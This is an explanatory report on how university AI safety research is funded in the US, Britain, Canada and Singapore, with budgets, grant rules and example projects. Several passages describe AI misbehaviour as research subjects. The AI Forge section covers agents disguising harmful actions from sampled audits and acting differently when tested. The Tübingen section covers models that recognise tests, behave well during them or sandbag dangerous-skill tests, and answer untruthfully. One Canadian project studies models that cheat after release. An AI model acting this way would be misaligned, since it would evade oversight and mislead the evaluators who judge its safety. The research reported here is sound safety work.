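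The Alabama school's minimum salary for a postdoc is $56,400. Aaronson would probably have to offer more, since people who can do this work can also get jobs at AI companies. A salary of $75,000 plus Austin's benefits rate of 32.7 percent comes to about $100,000. On these assumptions, the yearly budget could look like this:

| | With the 10 percent limit | At Austin's normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two postdocs | $200,000 | $200,000 |
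| PhD students | $269,000 (five) | $161,000 (three) |
| Travel, computing and other costs | $31,000 | $7,000 |
| Overhead | $50,000 | $182,000 |
| Total | $550,000 | $550,000 |

The funder's limit on overhead therefore lets the grant pay for about two more students. The university still has to heat the building and run the payroll, so it is in effect subsidizing the group. The budget includes no pay for Aaronson. If he charges a month or two of summer salary to the grant, as American professors often do, it will support one fewer student. Two postdocs and four or five students is still a good-sized group for theoretical work, which needs little equipment.

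AHOI has about $442,500 a year, or roughly $402,000 after 10 percent overhead. It also has to pay for its talks and other community building, so it can probably support fewer researchers than Aaronson can.

### Winning a grant and renewing it

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which was open to anyone with a suitable project. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Those with promising ideas then submitted a research plan, a timeline and a budget. A small grant might require only a short video call, while a larger one required more discussion. The staff hoped to decide within about two months.

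The call covered 21 research areas and marked the funder's favorites, which included tests that use backdoors. The topics under the heading "Trust from first principles" rested on an argument much like Aaronson's, that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because engineers have validated theories of how they work, and AI needs something similar. AHOI also fit the call, since one area was whether language models have stable values and goals. The funder set a high bar for purely conceptual work on AI risk, which philosophers might otherwise have proposed.

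Applications closed on April 15, 2025, but Coefficient Giving accepted revised and some late ones until July, and said in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that it would consider full proposals into August and September. It also offered to send money as gifts to universities that charge no overhead on them. AHOI's money is a gift, which would fit this arrangement, but it is unclear whether either Austin grant came through the call.

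Aaronson's grant probably did not come through the open call. He announced it in the month that applications closed, and one reader congratulated him on getting something bigger than "the original idea", so discussions had apparently started well before then. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Aaronson was easy to find because he had spent two years at OpenAI and a former student of his led a safety nonprofit. An equally able researcher without those connections would have had a better chance through the open call.

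Open Philanthropy has funded at least one professor twice. It supported research by Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, in 2017 and recommended a further $1.5 million over three years in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. The stated aims of the 2021 grant included a pipeline of younger researchers. If the funder judges Aaronson the same way, it may care as much about his students' later careers as about the theorems they prove.

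The funder's priorities can also change while its budget grows. Coefficient Giving closed a separate call, for research on AI governance, in January 2026. It said in *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* that it expected to give more in that area during 2026 but wanted its staff to spend more of their time looking for gaps themselves.

### If the money ends

Aaronson and Lederman would remain professors at Austin. Mahowald's post does not depend on AHOI either, although an assistant professor usually still has to pass a tenure review. Knox, a research professor, could be the one AHOI leader whose job is at risk, because research professorships at American universities are generally outside the tenure track and often depend on grants.

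PhD students have some protection if a grant ends. Most computer science PhD students receive support for their first five years through a mix of fellowships, research jobs and teaching jobs, according to UT Austin's *Cost & Aid*. The department provides this support only if funds are available. A student who lost a place on Aaronson's grant could probably teach for 20 hours a week instead, but would have less time for research. The students he was recruiting in late 2025 to start in fall 2026 are likely to need the department's support, because the grant should run out in about 2028 and their first five years will last until 2031.

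The postdocs have no such fallback. Aaronson offered two-year fellowships starting in fall 2026, which would end at about the same time as the grant. Without a renewal of the grant, the postdocs would have to leave and he could not replace them. The group would shrink to a professor and a few students, much as it was in April 2025.

Both groups could lose their money at once because both are funded by Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on one couple. Other organizations, including Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, pay for safety research, but Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder. The university's own Good Systems program offers much less, up to $50,000 per project for one year, according to UT Austin's *Good Systems Awards Seed Grants to Six Faculty Teams Advancing Human-Centered AI*. It would take 11 awards of that size to match one year of Aaronson's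 grant.

Federal grants, the usual alternative, were hard to count on in the spring of 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic computer science in American universities, had just halved its graduate fellowships. Aaronson wrote that his chances of new grants for quantum computing depended partly on whether the foundation would survive as "more than a shadow of what it was". Open Philanthropy's money let him hire when many of his colleagues could not plan ahead.

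Austin still receives federal support, however. The NSF renewed its funding for a machine learning institute there with $20 million over five years, according to Austin Journal's *NSF renews $20M grant for UT Austin's artificial intelligence institute*. That is $4 million a year, about four times the two safety groups' combined funding, although researchers at many other institutions share the institute's work, most of which is general AI research.

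On balance the grants were worth taking, since they added researchers without committing the university to anything, and it had no obvious alternative funder. The danger is that they may influence which subjects people choose to work on. Aaronson was still applying for money to work on quantum computing when he announced the alignment grant, and a tenured professor can return to an old field much faster than a student can finish a thesis in a new one.

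## The US National Science Foundation's safety program and other federal money

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was a US National Science Foundation (NSF) program that gave universities grants for AI safety research. It had two application deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. In 2026 NSF and the defense research agency DARPA opened a new program, AI Forge, which covers some of the same problems but treats them as matters of national security. Both programs fund fixed-term projects and create no permanent posts.

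### What NSF asked for in 2023

NSF published its call for proposals on February 27, 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. The stated aim of *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was to design learning-enabled systems whose safety their developers could ensure "with high levels of confidence". A learning-enabled system has a part that learned its behavior from data, so the term covers self-driving cars and power grids as well as chatbots.

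That much confidence is hard to get from ordinary testing. If a system completes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million clean tests, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. NSF therefore wanted researchers to test systems in realistic but pessimistic conditions and to monitor them after deployment for unforeseen hazards. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to check it on a simulation, a prototype or a working system.

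Part of the call was close to alignment research. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures, and it allowed for methods of examining a model's internals to find behavior that outside testing would miss. NSF excluded research on securing systems against attackers and projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate.

NSF offered two sizes of grant. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over as long as three years, and Synergy projects up to $1.5 million over as long as four. NSF expected to fund at most five of the first kind and four of the second at each deadline, which at the maximum sizes comes to

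5 × $800,000 + 4 × $1,500,000 = $10 million,

the amount it had planned for each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Spread over its full term, even the largest grant would provide only $375,000 a year, compared with the $550,000 a year that Aaronson has at Austin. NSF also set no special limit on overhead. If overhead applies to every cost, a $1 million grant at Austin's normal rate leaves about $627,000 for the research, compared with about $909,000 under Coefficient Giving's limit.

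Some of the money was private. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass it on to the projects. That sum was probably part of the planned $20 million, in which case a quarter of the program depended on the same funder as both Austin groups. But NSF ran the selection, and it barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Researchers who knew nobody at Open Philanthropy could therefore get its money through the usual scientific review.

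### Robots, power grids and two projects on generative AI

In October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. Fifteen universities shared the money, and the University of Pennsylvania, Berkeley and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign each took part in two projects. At least three must have been Synergy projects, because 11 Foundation projects at the maximum size would have cost only $8.8 million.

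Most of the projects were about machines that act in the physical world. Princeton's team planned a supervisor that would monitor a self-driving car or home robot and intervene before it did something unsafe. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked mainly on power systems. The University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios, find the ones in which self-driving software fails, and improve the software to prevent the same failures.

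The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina started from an established design called Simplex. In a Simplex system, a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal driving or flying, and a much simpler controller, which engineers have shown to be safe, serves as a backup. The system switches to the backup before the machine reaches a position from which the simple controller could not recover, so the whole system can be safe even if the complicated controller is not. The two universities wanted a version that could learn and adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles.

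One of the two Pennsylvania projects combined reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with conformal methods, which put a reliable margin around a prediction. Suppose a robot uses a camera to estimate its distance from a wall. The researchers collect n cases in which they know the true distance, record the size of the error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They then take the error at position

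k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the risk they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a risk of 5 percent, k is 95. If the 95th error is 40 centimeters, a new estimate will be off by no more than 40 centimeters with at least 95 percent probability, so the robot should leave that much extra room. This works for any neural network, however badly anyone understands it. But the new case has to come from the same conditions as the old ones, the same limitation that Aaronson's group wants to overcome.

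Several other teams worked on that limitation. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for example, set out to design algorithms that recognize data unlike anything in a system's training, to provide at least some warning.

Only two projects were mainly about generative AI. Harvard's would develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, with mathematical assurance that the systems would not stray from their intended behavior. The other, at UCLA and Illinois, would verify and enforce safety limits on AI that generates its output step by step, most likely language models, and its aims included aligning AI with human values.

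The small share is understandable, because applicants had three months to prepare and NSF wanted precise guarantees, which researchers in robotics and control engineering were used to giving. An engineer can define an unsafe state for a car, such as being less than a meter from a pedestrian, but no one has a comparable definition of a harmful answer from a chatbot. Most of the safety research therefore dealt with malfunctions in fairly specialized machines, and little of it with the advanced general-purpose systems that had caused the public alarm in 2023.

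The first round left $9.1 million of the planned $20 million. If NSF kept to its plan, which depended on available funds, that was enough for about nine more projects of the same average size after the January 2024 deadline, with the longest running until about 2028.

NSF's page for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is now marked "Archived", with no reason or date. NSF had planned the program for only two fiscal years, and archiving an expired call is routine, so the status doesn't mean that the government canceled it. Three-year grants from the first round should have ended around the fall of 2026, and the four-year grants have about another year.

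### Carnegie Mellon's center and an agency with three names

In 2024 another federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reportedly awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million to set up a center for AI measurement science. This field tries to turn claims such as "the model is reliable" into quantities that different laboratories can measure with the same result. Without such measurements, a company and an outside tester who disagree about a system's safety may be unable to resolve it.

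The sum is close to the $7 million that Northwestern's CASMI had for three years, but it is a weak guide to the center's durability unless we know how many years it covers. It is also unclear how closely the center has followed its original plan since the administration changed in January 2025. A center meant to help a government agency measure AI is especially vulnerable to changes in the agency's priorities.

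NIST's priorities did change. It also houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) described the renamed center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, the center would also develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and make voluntary agreements with developers. The center therefore continued testing, but it now had the job of serving the industry whose products it tested.

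By late November 2026 the agency had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change probably follows from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which promotes the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps the main sentence about the center's job almost the same as in 2025, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The second renaming looks much less important than the first.

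NSF is changing its vocabulary under the same order. Its *Super Intelligence* now says that the agency has funded super intelligence research since the early 1960s, so the term there means AI. NSF puts its spending on the whole field at more than $700 million a year. The $10 million a year it planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is about 1.4 percent of that.

### What AI Forge asks of universities

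AI Forge began with one line in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA in collaboration with NSF and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of research challenges, which DARPA released in *AI Forge* (2026) on June 1, 2026. The list has 15 challenges, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform.

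DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. A military system may have to act faster than people can supervise it, in situations where mistakes kill people. DARPA wants interpretability methods that find the causes of a decision inside a model. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input was associated with the decision. DARPA also wants automatic explanations, but warns that these could be fluent and wrong, leading people to trust a system too much.

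The part on AI control is the closest to worries about losing control of advanced AI. It covers systems that pursue a goal their designers did not intend, and agents that behave differently once they work out that they are being tested. One challenge is to build a secure sandbox for an agent that may not be trustworthy, which is the problem Morrisett raised at the launch of Binghamton's center.

A secure sandbox can slow an agent down. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in an hour and a safety check takes half a second. Checking every action before it happens would add 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. If only the riskiest 1 percent of actions need approval first, the delay falls to 50 seconds. DARPA suggests this kind of arrangement, with later monitoring and statistical audits for the other actions.

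The difficulty is that a harmful action may look harmless. If auditors examine a random 5 percent of the remaining actions, and an agent takes 20 harmful ones among them, the chance of examining at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Even then, the auditors have to recognize the action as harmful, and they can only do so after it has happened. University researchers could usefully study which actions need approval in advance and how an agent might disguise them.

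The third subject is adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working while an intelligent opponent attacks it. NSF had ruled out such research in 2023.

NSF said the partners would revisit the challenges every six months. For the second cycle, they combined some and moved others, leaving nine under four headings, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new heading, AI assurance, includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. Another new challenge is to control AI systems that do research and development on their own.

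### One year and one proposal per university

DARPA program manager Matthew Marge told universities to expect projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. His letter appeared in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. For the first cycle, the organizers capped each budget at $1.5 million, including overhead but not computing, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. A one-year project at the cap gets four times as much per year as the largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant, but ends two or three years sooner.

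Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. Teams first submit a five-page abstract. The program's governing council invites some teams to present their plans at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, whose team demonstrates its results to the council after 12 months.

A professor may need much of that year to recruit a postdoc, so teams that can immediately move existing staff from other work have a large advantage. The program could help an existing safety center through a funding gap, but it is badly suited to starting one.

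Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. At Austin, Aaronson's group and AHOI would have to submit a joint abstract or let the university choose among them and any other interested groups. Binghamton's new center may find the rules easier, since researchers can join another university's proposal without using up their own university's submission. Binghamton could lead one proposal with scientists from Cornell and Columbia, and each of those universities could still lead its own.

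The principal investigator must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project and must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Foreign researchers may take other roles if the government approves them before the pitch. NSF's 2023 call had no such citizenship rule. Such requirements are common in defense work, but many American computer science groups depend on students and postdocs from abroad, so these rules will exclude some leaders and slow some teams.

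The rules on results are more open. The work must be fundamental research, and winners should release what they build under a permissive open-source license. Other safety researchers could then use it, even those who would never take military money.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, according to its *AI Forge*. By late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, among them Binghamton, Austin, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and Harvard. It listed no active projects, although the first cycle had closed to applicants. In late November the platform still listed October 23 as the date for a new schedule. DARPA does not appear to have named any winners by then.

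Joining the forum commits a university to very little. The list of 129 names shows how many administrations wanted the option of applying, but it doesn't indicate how many professors will work on safety.

### Safety as a military requirement

The LessWrong post that carried Marge's letter welcomed AI Forge as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. There is a good case for this view, since armed forces will probably use AI agents whether or not anyone has made them safe, and an unreliable agent with access to weapons or secret networks could do enormous harm. DARPA also offers universities access to the most advanced models and the computing to study them, which NSF has struggled to provide. Ellen Zegura, acting head of NSF's computer science directorate, said in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that NSF would be "priced out" of the very highest end of computing.

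The case against AI Forge concerns its purpose. DARPA wants containment and runtime controls that do not reduce a mission's effectiveness, and it expects the research to speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. But safety and effectiveness will sometimes conflict. A monitor that pauses an agent in uncertain cases makes it safer but slower, and a military sponsor may prefer a faster agent. An agent that does exactly what its operator intends is also a success for AI Forge even if the operator intends something terrible, so better control does nothing to prevent misuse by the people in charge.

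The research questions in AI Forge are, on the whole, closer to the risks of advanced AI than those of most of the 11 projects from 2023. Its challenges deal with agents, misaligned goals and systems that recognize when they are being tested, and good answers would be useful well outside the military. The program's weaker point is that a council of government sponsors picks the winners and can change the challenges every six months, so a professor whose subject is dropped after one project may have to look elsewhere for money.

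### Federal money by year

The public figures for the main federal efforts are incomplete, and they mix awards with plans.

| Year | Program | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $10.9 million awarded |
| 2024 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, second round | $10 million planned |
| 2024 | NIST's award to Carnegie Mellon | $6 million reported |
| 2025 | No new round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems or AI Forge | None |
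| 2026 | AI Forge | $40 million listed, no period given |

The $40 million figure comes from a Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) press release about an agreement with NSF, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. Spread over four years, the money would match the old program's $10 million a year, but it will probably run out sooner. DARPA said it anticipated "several" awards. If that means six awards at the $1.5 million cap in each six-month cycle, the program would spend $18 million a year and use up the $40 million in a little over two years, not counting computing and administration.

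Some defense money lasts longer. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, October 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million Department of Defense grant to a team from Rutgers, Maryland, Illinois Chicago, MIT and Drexel. That is $1.5 million a year, which is not much to split among five universities. The team wants to combine machine learning with logical reasoning so that AI systems draw more reliable conclusions. The work is about reliability in general and only partly about preventing serious harm.

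Both sums are small compared with what the government spends on using AI for science. NSF has announced $400 million over four years for a network of automated laboratories, in partnership with the Astera Institute, a private foundation. That is $100 million a year, ten times the yearly budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF has found this money even though it lost more than 500 staff in 2025, according to FedScoop.

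Federal support for university safety research has clearly changed its name and purpose, but it is less clear that it has shrunk. The one NSF program with safety in its title ended on schedule, and planned spending on its successor is probably higher per year. But researchers faced a gap of almost two and a half years between the old program's last deadline and the new program's first request to universities. A group that won a three-year NSF grant in 2023 would have run out of money at about the time AI Forge was choosing its first projects, and could then have won at most another 12 months of funding.

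## Government money in Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore both use public money to pay university researchers for AI safety work. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, runs an international fund called the Alignment Project, which has awarded about £27 million to around 60 research teams. Singapore instead gave 50 million Singapore dollars to a single laboratory at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 made it the national AI safety institute. The British grants generally last two years at most, and Singapore's five-year grant ends in the fall of 2027.

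### How the Alignment Project chose 60 teams

The British government launched the fund on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million (about $20 million), according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the biggest private funder in the field, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

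The fund has a narrower subject than the NSF's 2023 program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's two main questions, which are how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Both questions are about loss of control, so a team that only wanted to make a warehouse robot more reliable would have had a weak case for funding.

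Researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply. They submitted a short expression of interest by September 10, and the timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week for shortlisting. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to work on its plan and budget with a research sponsor from the institute. A separate panel made the final decision, and the sponsors had no vote.

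The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The success rate was

60 / 800 = 7.5 percent,

or slightly less, because the institute gives the number of applications only as "800+". The first cut was much the harder one. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about six in ten of those won a grant.

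Lack of money was probably one reason the other 41 failed. After the first reading, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that about 100 applications were very promising. He put the funding gap at £13 million to £17 million. New partners then contributed £12 million, and the total reached £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the awards. That was about $36 million at the exchange rate then, nearly twice what NSF had planned for both rounds of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

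In February the institute called the £27 million "available". By August 2026 UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gave it as the sum awarded in the first round, to "over 60 projects". The average award is therefore about

£27,000,000 / 60 = £450,000.

This average may overstate the cash awarded, because the total could include computing credits. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing company, promised credits worth up to £5 million at the launch. Without the full £5 million, the average would be about £367,000. Individual awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

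### Who put in the money

The Alignment Project is more like a shared application process for many funders than a single fund. The institute leads it, but each funder may score applications by its own criteria and issue its own contracts. Most funders have not published what they contributed.

| Kind of funder | Members | Published contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public agencies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian AI Safety Institute with the research organization CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute | C$1 million (Canadian dollars) through CIFAR |
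| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Anthropic | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS |
| Charities and private investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |

The most surprising gap in the table is the British government's own share, since the institute belongs to a ministry and part of the money is public. OpenAI and AWS together may account for as much as 39 percent of the £27 million total, if that figure includes all of Amazon's credits. The fund is therefore only partly government money. Some company support for British researchers, such as Nvidia's gift of computing time, is not part of the fund.

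OpenAI's contribution is the largest publicly disclosed. It puts the institute in an awkward position, because one of the institute's main jobs is to test the models of companies like OpenAI. However, the money goes to outside researchers, and OpenAI had little chance to influence who got it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the $7.5 million as a way to fund more projects that had already passed review, with no effect on the selection process. The dates support this, since the institute had planned to finish its shortlist in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced the grant.

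Yoshua Bengio is more closely connected to the fund. He sits on its advisory board, and one of the 60 awards went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of selection, and an advisory board may have no part in choosing winners. But when the institute presented LawZero's project as one of three example grants, it named Bengio as the founder without mentioning his seat on the board or saying who, if anyone, had stepped aside from the decision.

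### What a grant can pay for

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute itself was paying, though the shorter period was not a strict limit. A grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries and a share of overhead. That is generous by British standards, as the research councils normally pay 80 percent of a project's full cost and the university covers the rest.

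The grants are much less useful for building a permanent group. They can pay a PhD student for work on the project, but they are not meant to fund a whole four-year PhD. They don't cover staff training or equipment that would be useful mainly after the project ends. The funder normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its progress, which a large university can manage more easily than a small nonprofit.

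A grant is a contract between the funder and the university. It ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, which could cause the project to collapse.

The institute wanted teams to start within about two weeks of signing. One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit, and the institute replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetables. The short terms still favor existing teams, as AI Forge's short terms do.

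Several of the winners are established professors from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Part of their project concerns memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget what it has learned about a user or a task, which no employer can do with an employee. This might give developers a new way to shape the system's behavior. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could help developers better predict what sort of model they will get. Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, plans to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, according to his department, Stanford MS&E.

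Like Aaronson, these professors can go back to their old subjects when the money ends. If some keep working on alignment and bring their students into it, that would be a good return on two years of funding.

### Tübingen: can a model tell that it is being tested?

One grant went to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which is a German research institute, not a university department, and shares its principal investigators with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center. The British ministry for science and technology is paying five researchers there to work full time for two years under Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko arrived in the fall of 2025, and the grant helped their new groups grow quickly.

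The announcement did not give the sum. If a researcher costs £65,000 a year with benefits, a plausible figure for Germany, the salaries come to

5 × 2 × £65,000 = £650,000,

which is above the fund's average but well below its limit of £1 million.

The researchers are studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Safety testing relies on a model behaving the same way in use as it did in the test, but a model that can tell the difference may not. It might behave well during the test because it has learned that tests reward good behavior, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills so that its developers underestimate it.

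Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction q of real cases. It recognizes a fraction r of all tests as tests, and in those it always behaves well. The testers will then measure a failure rate of

q × (1 − r).

If the true rate is 2 percent and the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests, the testers will see failures in only 0.2 percent of all tests. In 1,000 tests, they would expect two failures instead of 20. Running more tests would only make the wrong estimate more precise. To correct it, they would need to know r, and they can't rely on asking the model, since a model that behaves differently under observation may also answer untruthfully.

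The team plans several tools for the problem, including probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is treating a situation as a test. To check that these tools work, researchers need models whose test awareness they already know. The team will therefore publish recipes for "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease.

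Another tool is steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. If researchers can find the pattern that goes with "this is a test" and suppress it, they can see whether the model behaves worse. Much worse behavior would be a strong warning, although some failures might be side effects, since steering can also disturb other parts of the model's behavior. No change would be harder to interpret, because the model might be safe or the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

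The ELLIS Institute promised to release the results openly, including the datasets and code that other groups will need to check the findings. But developers train models on text from the internet, and a later model trained on descriptions of the tests may recognize them more easily. Researchers can keep some test cases private to reduce this risk.

The institute had no findings when it announced the grant in February 2026. The money should last until about early 2028, so a first judgment on the project will have to wait until its tools are available and other laboratories have tried them. The question is well chosen, because if models can recognize a test, every other safety measure that depends on testing becomes less reliable, including the government institute's own assessments.

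### Four Canadian projects

The same competition produced much smaller grants in Canada. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program and funds four of the projects. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). That is roughly £90,000, a fifth of the fund's average award, although a second year would double the amount.

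The four projects together cost C$660,000 in the first year and would cost C$1.32 million over two years. Neither sum matches the C$1 million in the headline. CIFAR may expect to extend only some of the projects, or the headline figure may include other support, such as the computing resources the teams also receive.

Two of the projects are at the University of Toronto, which has also made its own AI safety appointments. Zhijing Jin wants to use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to guarantee limits on misbehavior when many AI agents work together. Yonatan Kahn will generate artificial data from high-energy physics. Because the researchers know how they made the data, they can check whether a model has learned the data's underlying structure or only imitates surface patterns.

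The other two are at the University of Alberta and the Edmonton institute Amii. Linglong Kong is studying models that learn to cheat after their developers release them. According to Amii (2026), he will try to find out whether further training can reliably correct such a model or whether developers need a more basic safeguard.

Bei Jiang's project addresses the problem NSF raised in 2023 of how to measure a failure so rare that ordinary tests will probably never show it. Statisticians have tools for rare events such as floods and bridge collapses, but people who test language models seldom use them. CIFAR's announcement does not name the tools Jiang will use. One standard tool, splitting, shows how such methods can save work.

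Suppose a model gives away dangerous information in one conversation in a million, and that it always gets there by way of six smaller steps, each of which follows the previous one a tenth of the time. The researcher runs 1,000 conversations and keeps the roughly 100 that reach the first step. New runs then start from those conversations instead of from the beginning, and the researcher repeats this for every step. The estimated failure rate is the product of the six shares,

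0.1⁶ = 0.000001,

and the whole procedure takes about 6,000 runs. Ordinary testing would take a million runs to find one failure on average. The method needs a good way to measure how close a conversation has come to failure, however. It will miss a failure that happens suddenly, with no smaller steps before it.

If Jiang can adapt such methods to language models, one year of modest funding could have a lasting effect on how everybody tests them. But C$165,000 pays for perhaps one postdoc and a student, and a one-year grant with an uncertain extension is a poor offer to a postdoc who would have to move to Edmonton.

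### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the fund was due to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute was still telling applicants to expect it in March, but by August it had changed its notice to "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026." It gave no reason, but expected to offer other academic grants.

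The institute's leadership was also changing. Irving, who had looked for donors to fill the fund's gap, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* about two years after joining that he would leave for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He later became cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on the alignment of superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours. In August, Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, became its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). These changes may have contributed to the missing round, but it may have had other causes, such as the work of managing 60 grants at once.

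The UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme funded 20 projects on risks to infrastructure and society, including work by researchers at Leeds and King's College London, and the institute expected results within 12 months. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants*. Future programs may be of similar size, which would let some researchers continue their work but could not replace a grant like the one in Tübingen.

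### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore's institute began as a national research center for technology that helps people trust digital services, which Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, announced in June 2022. An early article, Biometric Update's *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center*, connected it with digital identity. The founding plan, as Asia Tech x Singapore presented it, was largely about research, products for companies and safer ways for businesses to share data. The government also wanted the center to train 100 research and development specialists.

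The Digital Trust Centre opened at Nanyang Technological University on November 1, 2022, four weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Two public bodies paid for it, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees Singapore's digital economy. They committed S$50 million over five years from October 1, 2022, according to the centre's *About Us* page. That is S$10 million a year, or about US$7 million at the exchange rate of the time.

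On May 22, 2024, IMDA designated the center as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The government could do this quickly because the center already had a budget, a director and offices. IMDA was soon discussing joint research with the American and British institutes, according to its *About Trust Technologies*.

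The designation does not seem to have come with much new money. Two years later the institute still mentioned only the original S$50 million, which has to cover all of the center's work. It does not appear to have published a separate AI safety budget or a staff count. Professor Lam Kwok Yan directs both the center and the institute, and in 2024 he was also an associate vice president of the university, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Dialogue on Digital Trust and Safe AI 2024*. Descriptions of the center sometimes give no figure for people except the target of 100 trained specialists, but that target covers all of digital trust and includes people who will work elsewhere.

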